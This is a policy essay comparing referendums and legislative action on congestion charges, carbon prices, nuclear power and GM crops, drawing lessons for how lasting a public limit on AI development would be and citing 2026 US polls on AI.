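A referendum involves everyone who votes, and governments find its result much harder to ignore than an assembly's advice. Carbon prices and congestion charges help show what a vote adds, because voters decided on some of them and legislatures imposed others, and many have been through a change of government, which some survived and others did not. A carbon price makes people or companies pay for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, through a tax or permits they must buy. A congestion charge makes drivers pay to enter the busy part of a city.

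### Stockholm's trial and referendum

Before the 2002 election, Stockholm's Social Democratic mayor promised not to introduce road tolls. The national Social Democrats then needed the Green Party's support to govern, and the Greens demanded a trial of congestion charges. *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* (Eliasson, 2014) describes the heated debate that followed. Opponents called for a referendum because they were confident of winning it. The Social Democrats quietly welcomed the idea, since people could then vote for the party and against the charge.

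During Stockholm's congestion charge trial, from January to July 2006, drivers paid about €1 to €2 each time they crossed into or out of the inner city. Traffic across the boundary fell by about 22% and congestion by 30% to 50%. In September, 51.3% of voters chose to keep the charge and 45.5% to drop it, according to the council minutes in Stockholms stad's *Anmälan av resultatet av folkomröstningen/trängselskatt den 17 september 2006* (2006). The minutes also record that the mayor said every party on the council had promised to treat the result as binding.

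Parties that had opposed the charge won both the city and the national elections held that day. The trial was over, so they could have abandoned the charge by doing nothing, but they brought it back in 2007. This is good evidence that a vote can bind a measure's opponents, at least if they have promised beforehand to respect it.

But they also had a financial reason. Local politicians had feared that a city with its own toll revenue would receive less national money for roads. In 2007 the national government agreed to match the revenue. In *Long-Term Effects of the Swedish Congestion Charges*, Börjesson calls this the turning point for political support. The vote probably brought the charge back, and the money then gave every party a reason to keep it.

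The result also depended on who could vote. Some surrounding municipalities held their own non-binding referendums, and a majority of all the votes combined opposed the charge. But only municipalities where polls had already shown a majority against the charge held these referendums, so the combined total is weak evidence of opinion in the region as a whole.

### Why people in Stockholm changed their minds

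Support fell as the charge approached and rose once it had begun. These are the percentages in favour, leaving out people who answered "don't know":

| 2004 | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 | 2010 | 2011 | 2013 | 2016 | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | 34 | 53 | 65 | 67 | 68 | 73 | 60 | 61 | 65 |

The figures up to 2011 are Eliasson's, from surveys that asked how people would vote in a referendum. The later ones come from Stockholms stad's *Medborgarenkät 2024 Trafik och resvanor i Stockholm* (2024), a city survey that asked whether the charge was a good or a bad measure. In 2024, for example, 51% called it good and 28% bad, so the figure is 51 / (51 + 28) ≈ 65%. Both questions give 67% for 2010, so it seems reasonable to join the two series.

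Eliasson found from the surveys that seeing traffic improve explained little of the rise in support, contrary to what many commentators had assumed. The share of people who thought the charge reduced congestion rose only slightly in 2006 and had fallen back to about its 2004 level by 2010, while support stayed high. Support more than tripled even among people who believed the charge had no effect. Self-interest cannot explain much of the change either, because support rose from 15% to 53% among drivers who paid the charge often.

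Eliasson thinks people came to see the charge as an environmental measure rather than a tax, and that many got used to it. Status quo bias is the psychological term for preferring things as they already are. People did not notice how much their views had changed. In 2006, 29% said they had become more positive about the charge that year, but in a 2007 survey only 13% remembered doing so.

Status quo bias seems to protect a measure only in its existing form. In January 2016 the city raised the peak-hour charge by 75% and extended it to a bypass that had been free. Support fell to 60%, its first drop since the charge began. Support for charging on the bypass, however, rose from 47% to 53% once drivers had started paying. Börjesson therefore advises cities not to begin with a simple scheme that they intend to tighten later. An AI regulator would find this advice hard to follow, because it would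 have to keep revising any capability limit as the technology changed.

The vote may also have raised support, which was 12 points higher in December 2007 than in April 2006. Eliasson's data cannot separate the effect of winning a referendum from the effect of living with the charge for longer. Gothenburg offers a partial comparison, because its charge remained in place after voters rejected it in a referendum.

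### Gothenburg's lost vote

In 2009 a small group of Swedish politicians negotiated a package of transport projects for Gothenburg, including a rail tunnel under the city, with almost no public involvement. A congestion charge would pay for part of the package. Many residents objected, and a new party opposed to the charge won seats on the city council in 2010. The charge began in 2013. A tabloid newspaper collected 57,000 signatures for a referendum, held in September 2014. According to Börjesson's figures, 55% voted to abolish the charge.

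The council kept the charge anyway to protect the tunnel's funding, as Transport & Environment's *Rail tunnel financing saves congestion charge Gothenburg* reports. The referendum was only advisory. *Trängselskatters administrativa kostnader* (2026), a report by the Swedish government agency Trafikanalys, examines the cost of collecting congestion taxes up to 2024, so the charge was still running a decade later.

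Attitudes improved in Gothenburg too, although the charge was kept after voters rejected it. Support was 27% just before the charge began and 51% in a poll soon after the referendum. In *Why experience changes attitudes to congestion pricing*, Börjesson, Eliasson and Hamilton (2016) concluded that status quo bias was the main reason for the change, and that none of it came from benefits being larger than people had expected. So a charge can gain support without a fair process or a favourable vote.

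But support fell after the charge rose in 2015 and kept falling for at least the next two years. In the 2018 city election, a new party that opposed the rail tunnel won about 17% of the vote. The parties that had ignored the referendum suffered politically, but the charge survived because they had already committed the revenue. A limit on AI that raised no money would lack that protection.

### Votes held before anyone has paid

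In February 2005, 74% of Edinburgh voters rejected a plan to charge drivers £2 a day, and the council dropped it. In 2008, 79% of voters in Greater Manchester rejected a charge that would have come with nearly £3 billion of transport investment. Both votes took place before any charge began, the stage at which support in the Swedish cities was also low. Börjesson recommends holding a trial before any referendum, though she admits that a city might spend heavily on equipment that voters then tell it to remove.

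*Political and Public Acceptability of Congestion Pricing* describes Stockholm as the only case in which citizens had decided on road pricing after trying a particular scheme. Milan held a similar vote in 2011, when 79% voted to extend and strengthen a charge on polluting vehicles that had begun in 2008. The charge that replaced it covers nearly all cars and is still in force.

London and New York held no referendum on their congestion charges. Ken Livingstone promised a charge in his successful campaign for mayor of London in 2000 and introduced it in 2003. His successor, Boris Johnson, scrapped a westward extension at the end of 2010 but kept the original zone.

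New York State's legislature authorised a congestion charge for Manhattan in 2019. Governor Kathy Hochul suspended it in June 2024, weeks before it was due to start, and then revived it at $9 a day instead of $15. A Siena poll that December found 51% of the state's voters against the charge and 29% for it. It began on January 5, 2025. The next month the Trump administration tried to withdraw federal approval, but a federal judge blocked the attempt in May, and the charge remained in force after its first year. Opposition weakened in later polls, as it had in Sweden. The state planned to use the revenue to support $15 billion of investment in public transport, so abolishing the charge would create a large shortfall in the transit authority's budget.

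### Washington State says no three times

Voters in Washington State have rejected a carbon tax, a carbon fee and the repeal of a carbon market. The tax, which got 41% of the vote in 2016, would have charged $25 a tonne and returned the money mainly through a lower sales tax and payments to poorer families. Environmental groups disagreed about it, according to Eos' *Carbon tax initiative fails in Washington State*. Some objected that its sponsors had not involved minority and low-income groups and that the state might lose revenue for other programmes.

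The 2018 proposal would have spent the money on clean energy and affected communities to address those objections. Crosscut's *Washington voters reject carbon fees for second time* (2018) reports that an early October poll found 50% in favour and 14% undecided. Opponents, financed mostly by oil companies, then spent millions of dollars on advertising, and 56% voted no.

*Can Pigou at the Polls Stop Us Melting the Poles?* (Anderson, Marinescu and Shor, 2019) estimated that the two campaigns cut support by 20 percentage points. Polls taken before a campaign therefore look like a poor guide to how a costly measure would do, and a limit on AI would face opponents at least as rich as the oil companies. Ideology explained 90% of the variation in votes between precincts. Conservatives preferred the tax that returned the money and liberals preferred the fee that spent it, so changing the design gained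 some voters and lost others.

In 2021 Washington's Democratic legislature passed a carbon market anyway. E&E News' *Washington state voters saved their carbon market* explains that the state sets a yearly limit on emissions from major polluters, and those that cannot cut enough must pay. Trading began in 2023. In November 2024 opponents put a repeal on the ballot, and 62% of voters rejected it.

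In *Voters upheld Washington's major climate law*, Pailthorp (2024) reports that supporters hoped other states would copy the law. But party loyalty explains much of the result, since 38% voted for repeal and Donald Trump won about 39% of the state's vote on the same day. It cannot explain why support for the 2016 carbon tax was about 12 points below Hillary Clinton's vote share, while support for the 2024 law was about 5 points above Kamala Harris's.

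One possible reason is that a "no" vote kept the status quo each time. Voters who were confused or wary could reject a new tax in 2016 and, for the same reason, reject the repeal of the climate law in 2024. By 2024 many people also had something to lose. Cornfield reports in *Voters reject measure to repeal landmark Washington climate law* that the state had credited $200 to some household electricity bills that September and that 37 agencies were spending the revenue. The law's defenders raised $16.4 million.

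They also had allies that the earlier measures lacked. Governing's *Washington voters say yes to taxing carbon emissions* (2024) quotes Governor Jay Inslee's count of 500 organisations against repeal, including unions and businesses. The oil company BP, which had spent about $13 million to defeat the 2018 fee, also opposed repeal. This is policy feedback of the kind that kept American airlines deregulated, but the credits, the allies and the advantage of being the status quo were all present at once, so nobody can tell how much each contributed.

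### Switzerland drops the tax

Swiss voters rejected a climate law on June 13, 2021, with 51.6% against, the same day they first upheld the Covid-19 Act. The law would have raised the maximum tax on heating fuels from 120 to 210 francs a tonne of CO2, added up to 12 centimes to a litre of petrol and taxed airline tickets. On June 18, 2023, when the Covid law won its third vote, 59.1% approved a new climate law that committed the country to net zero emissions by 2050.

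The second law contained no new taxes or bans and offered 3.2 billion francs in subsidies for replacing old heating systems and for cleaner technology. Voters may not have changed their minds, because parliament had removed the part they would have paid for directly. If an AI referendum passed with a broad goal and no enforceable limit, it would show little about whether the public would accept a costly limit.

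The existing tax on heating fuels, which began in 2008, stayed in force. In January 2022, seven months after the lost vote, an older law automatically raised it to 120 francs because the country had missed its emissions target, and few people noticed. Ireland's automatic increases, by contrast, stopped when fuel prices rose.

### Carbon prices without a referendum

Australia's carbon price began much like Stockholm's congestion charge. Julia Gillard promised before the 2010 election that a government she led would not introduce a carbon tax, and then needed the Greens' support to govern. A carbon price on several hundred large emitters began in July 2012 at A$23 a tonne, with tax cuts and higher pensions to compensate households. The opposition leader, Tony Abbott, campaigned to "axe the tax" and won the September 2013 election. His government repealed the carbon price in July 2014.

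Australians never voted separately on the carbon price, as people in Stockholm did on the congestion charge. They could remove it only by voting out the government, so people who were tired of Gillard's divided party and voted against it were also voting against the price. The election winners in Stockholm had also promised to follow a referendum they might lose, whereas Abbott had promised repeal. A separate vote might have forced him to accept the price, but it might just as easily have ended it a year earlier. His government also tried to abolish a public bank that invested in clean energy, but the Senate refused.

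British Columbia introduced a carbon tax in 2008 at C$10 a tonne and used the revenue to cut other taxes. The opposition New Democrats campaigned against it in the 2009 provincial election and lost. They later accepted the tax and raised it once in government. For more than a decade, no major party in the province seriously tried to abolish it.

The agreement broke down after carbon taxes became a party issue in national politics. Canada's federal government had introduced a fuel charge in 2019 in provinces without a sufficient carbon price, and Justin Trudeau's Liberals won elections in 2019 and 2021 while defending it. As the rate rose to C$80 a tonne in 2024 and living costs increased, the Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre made repeal his main promise. Mark Carney, who succeeded Trudeau, set the federal consumer charge to zero from April 1, 2025, and British Columbia's New Democratic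 government ended its consumer tax the same day.

This is the hardest case for the idea that people get used to a cost, because British Columbia's tax had lasted almost 17 years, longer than any other measure here that was scrapped. Börjesson's evidence from Sweden suggests that frequent increases may have kept reminding people of it. Both governments kept carbon prices for large industrial emitters, which voters do not see at the petrol pump. But Australia's price also applied to large companies, and Abbott defeated it by talking about electricity bills. Voters might be less likely to turn against a limit on AI than a fuel tax until someone can show them what the limit costs them.

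France added a carbon tax to its fuel taxes in 2014. Parliament later approved raising it from €44.60 a tonne in 2018 to €86.20 in 2022. The yellow vest protests, which followed several increases and came as oil prices were rising, ended that plan in December 2018, and the rate stayed frozen. The government's legal mandate and large parliamentary majority did not persuade the protesters to accept the tax.

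### Compensation that people do not see

Canada returned the revenue from its federal carbon charge to households as a rebate, and about 80% got back more than they paid. Researchers surveyed people in five provinces five times between February 2019 and May 2020 to see whether the rebate built support. Just after the first payments, only 55% of people in Ontario and 75% in Saskatchewan knew they had received one. On average, Ontarians estimated the rebate at C$149 when it was C$217, and people in Saskatchewan estimated C$268 when it was C$444.

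Support hardly moved in Ontario over those 15 months, and in Saskatchewan it rose by 5 points to only 32%. The researchers then showed half the respondents in the two provinces their true rebate. Seeing the figure did not increase support, and it made people, especially Conservative voters, less likely to think the rebate covered their costs. In Ontario, 75% of Liberal supporters backed carbon pricing in the last survey, compared with 32% of Conservatives, so most people seem to have judged the policy by who proposed it.

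The same researchers found that 85% of Swiss residents did not know they received a health insurance discount funded by the carbon tax, although the scheme was more than ten years old. Showing people the discount raised support for the existing tax by about a fifth of a standard deviation but did not make them more willing to accept an increase.

These results are evidence against using compensation to protect a measure, at least when the money arrives as a line on a tax return or an insurance bill. Washington's $200 credits, which came just before the vote, may have worked better. Concentrated benefits look more promising than widely shared ones. Gothenburg's politicians had a tunnel to defend and BP had adapted to the carbon market, while many Canadians underestimated their rebate or did not know they had received one.

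### Fairness, effectiveness and trust

A 2022 meta-analysis of 89 datasets, covering 119,465 people in 33 countries, compared 15 possible influences on public opinion about climate taxes and laws. Support was most closely related to whether people believed a measure was fair and effective. It was weakly related to knowledge about climate change and had almost no relationship with age, sex and other demographic traits.

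Perceived fairness here mostly concerns who pays and who benefits rather than how the decision was made, so a fair vote could still approve a tax that people think is unfair. The pooled studies also mainly show who supports a measure at one point in time. In each of Eliasson's surveys, belief that the charge was effective distinguished supporters from opponents, but it explained little of the change in opinion. Opposition may even cause doubts about effectiveness, because people who expect to lose money from a charge tend to call it ineffective.

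*Public opinion about climate policies* (Fairbrother) attributes much of the opposition to carbon taxes to political distrust. This explanation fits France, where many protesters thought the tax was an excuse to raise money. It fits Switzerland less well, because voters there approved the government's emergency powers and rejected its fuel taxes on the same day.

### Which explanation survives the comparison

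| Measure | Who authorised it | Popular vote | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm charge, 2006 | National parliament | Approved after a trial | In force |
| Gothenburg charge, 2013 | National parliament, at the city's request | Rejected, but only advisory | In force |
| London charge, 2003 | Mayor | None | In force, without the extension |
| New York charge, 2025 | State legislature | None | In force after a federal challenge |
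| Edinburgh charge | City council proposed it | Rejected | Never began |
| Washington carbon market, 2023 | State legislature | Repeal rejected | In force |
| Swiss heating fuel tax, 2008 | Parliament | Increase rejected | In force |
| Australian carbon price, 2012 | Parliament | None | Repealed in 2014 |
| British Columbia carbon tax, 2008 | Provincial legislature | None | Consumer tax ended in 2025 |
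| Canadian consumer charge, 2019 | Parliament | None | Ended in 2025 |
| French carbon tax increases | Parliament | None | Cancelled in 2018 |

The two measures that voters upheld are still in force, and none of the four measures lost after adoption had been put to a referendum. This seems to support putting costly rules to a vote, but the congestion charges in London, New York and Gothenburg and the Swiss tax all survived without winning one. Sweden has had one of the world's highest carbon taxes since 1991 and has never held a referendum on it.

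Party conflict fits the losses better. In Australia and Canada, a party with a real chance of winning power promised repeal, and the measure fell. Stockholm's charge became safe once every party accepted it, and British Columbia's carbon tax was safe as long as every party there did. But party conflict does not explain the result in Washington, where most precincts voted along ideological lines and the law still won easily. The Democrats' strength there probably decided whether the law could survive, and the revenue it raised and the advantage of the status quo probably increased its margin.

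Selection makes all these comparisons uncertain. Governments choose when to hold a referendum, and opponents demand one when they expect to win, so measures that face a vote differ from those that don't. Stockholm and Washington both voted on measures already in place that opponents had failed to stop. Stockholm was also an unusually good site for a charge, since water surrounds the inner city and most rush-hour travellers already used public transport. Researchers have studied it heavily because its success was surprising. Leaders who expected to lose never proposed a charge, and uncontested carbon taxes attract little research. With about a dozen cases and at least five explanations, a different choice of cases could easily change the ranking.

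If a government put an AI limit to a renewal vote, as the Swiss did with their Covid law, it could copy Stockholm by running a short trial first and getting every party to promise to respect the result. Voters might learn that the losses companies had predicted did not occur. But a seven-month pause in training new models would give most people little experience to judge by, because they would keep using the old ones. Companies could also postpone their largest projects until after the vote, and rivals abroad would not have to pause.

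## Popular votes against nuclear power and genetically modified crops

A carbon price or congestion charge lets people carry on as before if they pay. Voters in four European countries have gone further and told companies to stop using a technology, or not to start. Most of these votes concerned nuclear power, and one, in Switzerland, concerned genetically modified (GM) crops, whose genes scientists have altered in a laboratory. These are the closest precedents for a public vote on limiting AI, because in each case much of the affected industry opposed the limit. The oldest vote was held in 1978, long enough ago to show whether the limit lasted.

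### Austria's unused reactor

Austria began building a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, on the Danube, in 1972. In 1976 the government started an information campaign about nuclear energy, which set off a national argument and large protests. According to Haus der Geschichte Österreich's *Preventing the Nuclear Power Plant*, the conservative People's Party withdrew its support for the plant in 1977, and the youth wing of the governing Social Democrats proposed a referendum. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky, who expected to win, said he would resign if he lost.

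On November 5, 1978, Austrians voted against starting the Zwentendorf nuclear plant by 1,606,777 to 1,576,709, or 50.5% to 49.5%. The reactor was already built, and it would have started if about 15,000 people had voted the other way. *After the referendum*, a page on the plant's own website, puts the total cost, including years of maintenance and eventual liquidation, at 14 billion schillings, or just over €1 billion.

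Kreisky stayed in office, and his government helped to pass a ban on nuclear power within six weeks of losing the vote. Parliament approved it unanimously on December 15, as Naturschutzbund's *40 Jahre Zwentendorf* recounts. The ban was only an ordinary law, and the plant's owners, industry and trade unions wanted to reverse it. In 1980 a petition to open the plant collected about 421,000 signatures, and a rival petition to keep it closed collected about 147,000. But a poll of 1,500 Austrians that summer, cited by the campaign group PLAGE, found that 52.5% still opposed the plant. By then Kreisky's job no longer depended on the answer, so the 1978 result was probably more than a protest against him.

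From 1979 to 1983 the Social Democrats held 95 of the 183 seats in the lower house and could have repealed the ban alone. They didn't, because the parties had agreed that reopening the question would take a two-thirds majority. A last attempt failed in parliament in March 1985, and the owners agreed to liquidate the company that month. The Chernobyl disaster a year later ended the remaining debate. In 1999 parliament put the ban into the constitution, where it remains.

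Austrians usually attribute their rejection of nuclear power to the fight over the Zwentendorf plant. In *Die Ablehnung der Kernenergie in Österreich*, Bayer treats it as an open question whether the protest movement created the consensus against nuclear power. The 1978 referendum was nearly tied, which suggests that Austrians had not yet reached a consensus. The vote stopped the plant from opening, and agreement came over the following years, when there was no working reactor to defend.

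### Sweden and Italy

Sweden held a referendum on nuclear power on March 23, 1980, a year after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. All three options on the ballot promised to phase out nuclear power. The first two, which won 58% between them, allowed companies to finish and use up to 12 reactors before closing them. The third, with 38.7%, would have closed the six reactors then running within ten years. Parliament then set 2010 as the end date. By 1985 Sweden had 12 reactors, twice as many as at the time of the vote, and they later supplied about half of its electricity.

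The vote was only advisory, and the long deadline left the costly closures to politicians who had never promised to carry them out. Parliament dropped the 2010 deadline in 1997. The government closed one reactor in 1999 and another in 2005, and paid their owner billions of kronor in compensation. In June 2010, the year the last reactor was supposed to close, parliament voted 174 to 172 to let companies replace old reactors with new ones. In 2025 it approved state loans and price guarantees for new reactors, and the state-owned utility Vattenfall shortlisted two suppliers of small reactors for a site beside its Ringhals plant.

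Italians voted on three nuclear questions in November 1987, 18 months after Chernobyl. The questions were narrow because this type of Italian referendum can only repeal a law or part of one. Voters ended the central government's power to choose sites when regions failed to, payments to towns that accepted nuclear or coal plants, and the state utility ENEL's right to take part in nuclear projects abroad. Between 72% and 81% voted for each repeal. No question mentioned closing a reactor, but politicians treated the result as a vote against nuclear power, and Italy had shut its last reactors by 1990.

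Silvio Berlusconi's government later planned to build new reactors, and opponents forced another referendum in June 2011, three months after the Fukushima accident in Japan. The government had suspended its plan that spring, which might have made the vote unnecessary, but a court let the vote go ahead. On a turnout of 55%, 94% voted to repeal the new law. Giorgia Meloni's government is now trying again. In October 2025 it approved a bill asking parliament for the power to write rules for new reactors, arguing that small modern designs are a different technology from the one voters rejected.

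A popular decision can be reversed with little public notice. In 2004 the Italian parliament let the country's companies run nuclear plants abroad again, and ENEL bought a controlling share of Slovakia's main electricity company, which operates several reactors. Few Italians noticed that this reversed the only part of the 1987 vote that had expressly restrained a company. Italy itself remained without reactors, which was the result people remembered, although that question had never been on the ballot.

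### Swiss votes on reactors

In September 1990, 54.5% of Swiss voters approved a ten-year moratorium on new nuclear plants. On the same day they rejected a proposal to close the existing ones. The moratorium was written into the constitution and expired in 2000. In 2003, 58% voted against extending it. By 2008 the electricity companies had applied to build three new plants.

After Fukushima, the Swiss government stopped applications for new reactors and decided to phase out nuclear power. In 2017, 58% of voters approved an energy law that banned new plants from 2018. Six months earlier, 54% had rejected fixed closing dates for existing ones. Since 1990, Swiss voters have twice stopped companies from building reactors but have refused every time to shut those already running. Voters might likewise be much more willing to ban more powerful AI models than to give up models they already use.

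The 2017 ban is now at risk. Right-wing politicians and business representatives launched the "Stop the Blackout" initiative, which would have protected all climate-friendly ways of generating electricity in the constitution. The government proposed a milder alternative that removed the ban from ordinary law. The lower house's energy committee backed this plan by 13 votes to 12, Swissinfo reported, and parliament approved it in June 2026, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss parliament reopens door to nuclear power* (2026). The sponsors then conditionally withdrew the initiative, according to SRF's *«Blackout stoppen»*.

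But opponents can force a referendum on such a change, as they did on the Covid-19 Act. World Nuclear News' *Swiss citizens may get to vote on construction of new reactors* (2026) reports that the Greens, the Social Democrats, the Green Liberals and their allies say they collected more than 131,800 signatures, well over the 50,000 required. The vote will take place on February 28, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to vote on nuclear power in February 2027*. The national business federation and the big electricity companies are campaigning to lift the ban, although no company has a concrete project. In an online poll in September 2024, 53% supported lifting it.

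### A five-year pause on GM crops that has lasted 21 years

In the early 2000s the Swiss parliament wrote a law on gene technology and rejected several proposals for a moratorium. Farmers, environmentalists and consumer groups then collected signatures for a popular initiative to keep Swiss farming free of genetic engineering for five years. The government, both chambers of parliament, business associations and the three main parties of the centre and right opposed the initiative (Menzi 2010, *Denkpause bei Gentechprodukten*). The lower house split evenly, and its president cast the deciding vote against it. In November 2005, 55.7% of voters and a majority in every canton approved the initiative.

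In a survey after the vote, 68% mistakenly thought it concerned a general ban on GM products. The moratorium stopped farmers from growing GM crops, but it exempted research and still let companies apply to import GM food and animal feed.

The constitutional clause expired in 2010. Parliament has since extended the moratorium five times by ordinary law, to 2013, 2017, 2021, 2025 and 2030. The government had opposed the initiative but proposed the first extension itself. According to the Swiss Federal Council's *Botschaft zur Änderung des Gentechnikgesetzes* (2021), all 25 cantons that commented supported the fourth extension, as did the Swiss People's Party and the successor to the Christian Democrats, both of which had opposed the moratorium in 2005. Swissinfo reported that nobody in the upper house voted against the extension to 2030 in 2025, and two members abstained.

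The Swiss moratorium on GM crops cost little, and a well-organised group wanted it. Swissinfo's *Farmers say Switzerland isn’t ready for GM plants* reports that a national research programme concluded that GM plants were harmless but that their economic benefit to Swiss farmers would be "modest". The farmers' association supported an extension anyway, and the government has repeatedly described GM-free farming as a mark of quality for Swiss produce. Farmers were the moratorium's best organised defenders even though it restricted them, whereas Mancur Olson expected small groups with a lot at stake to defeat restrictions that benefit the public. The seed companies that opposed the moratorium could still do research in Switzerland and sell their seeds elsewhere.

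Supporters had presented the moratorium as time to learn, but parliament extended it even after the research found no special risk to the environment. In 2017 parliament also rejected a government plan for zones in which farmers could grow GM crops, and deleted an instruction to write rules for growing them alongside other crops. That left no plan for ending the moratorium. This may encourage people who want a lasting limit on AI, but it should worry those who want a ban to end when the evidence allows. Isliker, Fischer and Hettich (2026), in *Das Gentechnikrecht im Wandel*, argue that the moratorium is no longer a proportionate way to protect health and the environment, because the science increasingly shows that GM plants carry no greater risks than conventional ones. Even a popular rule can lose its normative legitimacy when the evidence stops supporting it.

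The moratorium on GM crops could remain in force until 2030 and beyond but cover fewer plants. The government has drafted a separate law for gene-edited plants that contain no genes from other species, which the moratorium currently covers. The business federation economiesuisse calls the draft too restrictive in *Neue Züchtungsverfahren* (2026). The European Union has loosened its own rules for many such plants, and Schuller reports in *Gentech* that this is putting pressure on Switzerland. Breeders could achieve much of what they want with techniques the moratorium no longer covers. An AI limit that defined dangerous models by how developers trained them could become outdated in the same way.

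### Why some of the limits lasted

| Vote | Result | Cost of the limit | Main opponents of the limit | Legal form | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, 1978 | 50.5% against opening the plant | A finished plant, 14 billion schillings in all | Government, utilities, industry, unions | Ordinary law, in the constitution since 1999 | In force |
| Sweden, 1980 | Every option was a phase-out | Small until reactors began to close in 1999 | Utilities, heavy industry | Advisory vote, then acts of parliament | Abandoned; new reactors planned |
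| Italy, 1987 | 72% to 81% for three repeals | Early closure of the remaining reactors | Nuclear industry | Repeal of parts of laws | No reactors |
| Switzerland, 1990 | 54.5% for a ten-year moratorium | No new plants for ten years | Government, parliament, utilities | Temporary constitutional clause | Expired in 2000 |
| Italy, 2011 | 94% for repeal | Planned plants | Government, ENEL | Repeal of a law | No reactors, but government wants them |
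| Switzerland, 2017 | 58% for the energy law | No new plants | Swiss People's Party, parts of industry | Ordinary law | In force; vote on lifting it in February 2027 |
| Switzerland, 2005 (GM crops) | 55.7% for a five-year moratorium | "Modest" gains that farmers gave up | Government, parliament, business | Temporary constitutional clause, then ordinary law | In force until the end of 2030 |

Which limits lasted depended less on the size of the majority than on what each country would have had to give up. Austria's limit, backed by a tiny majority, has outlasted the one that a larger Swiss majority backed in 1990. Austria had no working reactor, plenty of hydropower and neighbours with electricity to sell. Its utilities built a coal plant near Zwentendorf, and for most of this century the country imported more electricity than it exported, some of it from countries with nuclear plants. Italy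 burned more gas and bought power from France, which generates most of its electricity in reactors. Sweden, by contrast, depended on its reactors when the time came to close them, and its large industry used their power.

Imports kept the cost of these limits low but also made them less effective. Austria's ban could not prevent an accident at a Czech or German plant, and the Swiss may eat meat from animals raised on GM soya. The bans lasted partly because people could still use nuclear electricity and GM products from other countries.

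Nuclear accidents decided several of these votes, but their influence seems to fade unless people also find the ban easy to live with. Sweden received heavy fallout from Chernobyl but lifted its ban on new reactors 24 years later. The Swiss vote in 2027 will come 16 years after Fukushima, at a time when many people worry more about climate change and secure energy supplies.

Countries that never held a vote have similar records. Denmark's parliament excluded nuclear power from its energy plans in 1985, and the country still has no nuclear power stations. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023 without a referendum, whereas Belgium's parliament repealed its phase-out law in 2025. In 2015 the European Union let its members ban the growing of GM crops, after which 17 banned it in their whole territory and two more in part of theirs. Such limits could therefore last without a popular vote. A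 vote may have mattered most in Austria, where the referendum was the only thing that kept a finished reactor from opening.

### Legal entrenchment

A rule is entrenched when changing it takes more than the ordinary majority needed to pass a law. Amending Austria's constitution takes two-thirds of the votes in the lower house, so 62 of its 183 members can block a change. But parliament only added the nuclear ban to the constitution 21 years after the referendum, when no large party wanted to build a reactor. Nobody has seriously tried to repeal it, so we don't know whether the clause would stop a determined government. The informal agreement of 1978 probably did more to protect the ban, because it kept the ban in place when a governing party wanted to lift it.

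Switzerland twice used a weaker method, writing a moratorium with an expiry date into its constitution. When the nuclear moratorium expired, its supporters had to win another popular vote to renew it, and they lost, whereas parliament replaced the expired moratorium on GM crops with an ordinary law. Both clauses had the same legal form, so the outcomes differed because of how many influential groups still wanted the limit when it expired.

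Swiss voters can force a referendum on a new law, which gives even an ordinary statute some protection. Parliament cannot quietly reverse the statute, as Italy's parliament did with ENEL, but the right to a referendum does not protect it if voters have changed their minds.

Italy has a different safeguard. In 2012 its Constitutional Court struck down a law on local public services because it restored rules that voters had repealed in 2011, on the same day they rejected nuclear power. The court held that parliament could not do this when nothing relevant had changed since the vote. A government can still argue that circumstances have changed, so it matters to Meloni's ministers that small reactors count as a new technology. Companies could make the same argument about AI within months of any vote.

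### What frontier AI has in common with these cases

A country without a leading AI company could copy Austria fairly easily. Its voters could ban the training of the most powerful models, which nobody there was about to train, and people would keep using foreign ones. The ban would probably last but do almost nothing for safety. If the country also banned foreign models, its people and businesses would lose something they couldn't replace locally, and its position would be closer to Sweden's.

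The United States resembles Sweden more than Austria. It has the world's strongest AI companies, and much of its economy already uses their products. Electricity is the same whether it comes from a reactor or a river, but a better AI model may do things that no older one can. A limit would therefore put the country at a growing disadvantage as foreign models improved, even if people kept today's models, and fear of losing ground to a rival state would add to the pressure for repeal. Getting the missing capability from a neighbour would also bring the danger that the limit was meant to prevent.

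There is also no obvious counterpart to the Swiss farmers. Some workers whose jobs AI threatens, or firms that sell human-made work, might come to believe that a limit makes what they sell more valuable, just as the farmers believe being GM-free makes their produce more valuable. But their reasons for supporting the limit might not include the risk of catastrophe, and they might care more about restricting the use of current models than about pausing the training of new ones.

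Entrenchment would also be hard in the United States. Amending the constitution takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and the approval of 38 states, and there is no national referendum. California, where several of the leading companies are based, has something close to the Swiss safeguard. When its voters pass a law by ballot initiative, the legislature cannot amend or repeal it without their approval, unless the initiative allows it. Lobbyists in the state capital would therefore find it difficult to undo an AI limit passed this way. But the limit would bind only activity within California's reach, companies could move their training elsewhere, and Congress could override it.

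The best time to restrict a technology may be before people depend on it. Austria voted just before its Zwentendorf reactor was due to start, and Swiss farmers had never grown GM crops commercially. That is a reason to limit AI capabilities before anyone releases them. But AI companies would already have spent heavily on data centres, as Zwentendorf's builders had on the reactor, and could use them to run existing models while campaigning for another vote.

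## What the public says about limits on AI

In repeated polls in autumn 2026, large majorities of Americans wanted caution on AI. The polls were taken just after the heads of several AI companies had called for slower AI development and shortly before the midterm elections. A government planning to limit AI would need to know how many of those people would still want the limit once it made them worse off, and how many would vote against a politician who removed it.

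### Wide agreement that AI is moving too fast

In late September, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and only 8% too slowly, according to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). The majority included 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, questioned 2,140 people from a randomly recruited panel, which avoids the bias of polls that people volunteer for. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten people said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. About half considered promoting innovation that important, and slightly fewer said so about competing with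 China.

A Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters a week later found similar attitudes. International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026) reports that 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted stricter government regulation of AI, and that 57% of voters thought the Trump administration was not taking the risks seriously enough. The interviews began the day after President Trump and AI executives announced voluntary safety commitments. Christopher Wlezien's thermostatic model predicts that demand for rules falls when people think the government has acted, so most voters either had not noticed the announcement or did not count voluntary commitments as government action.

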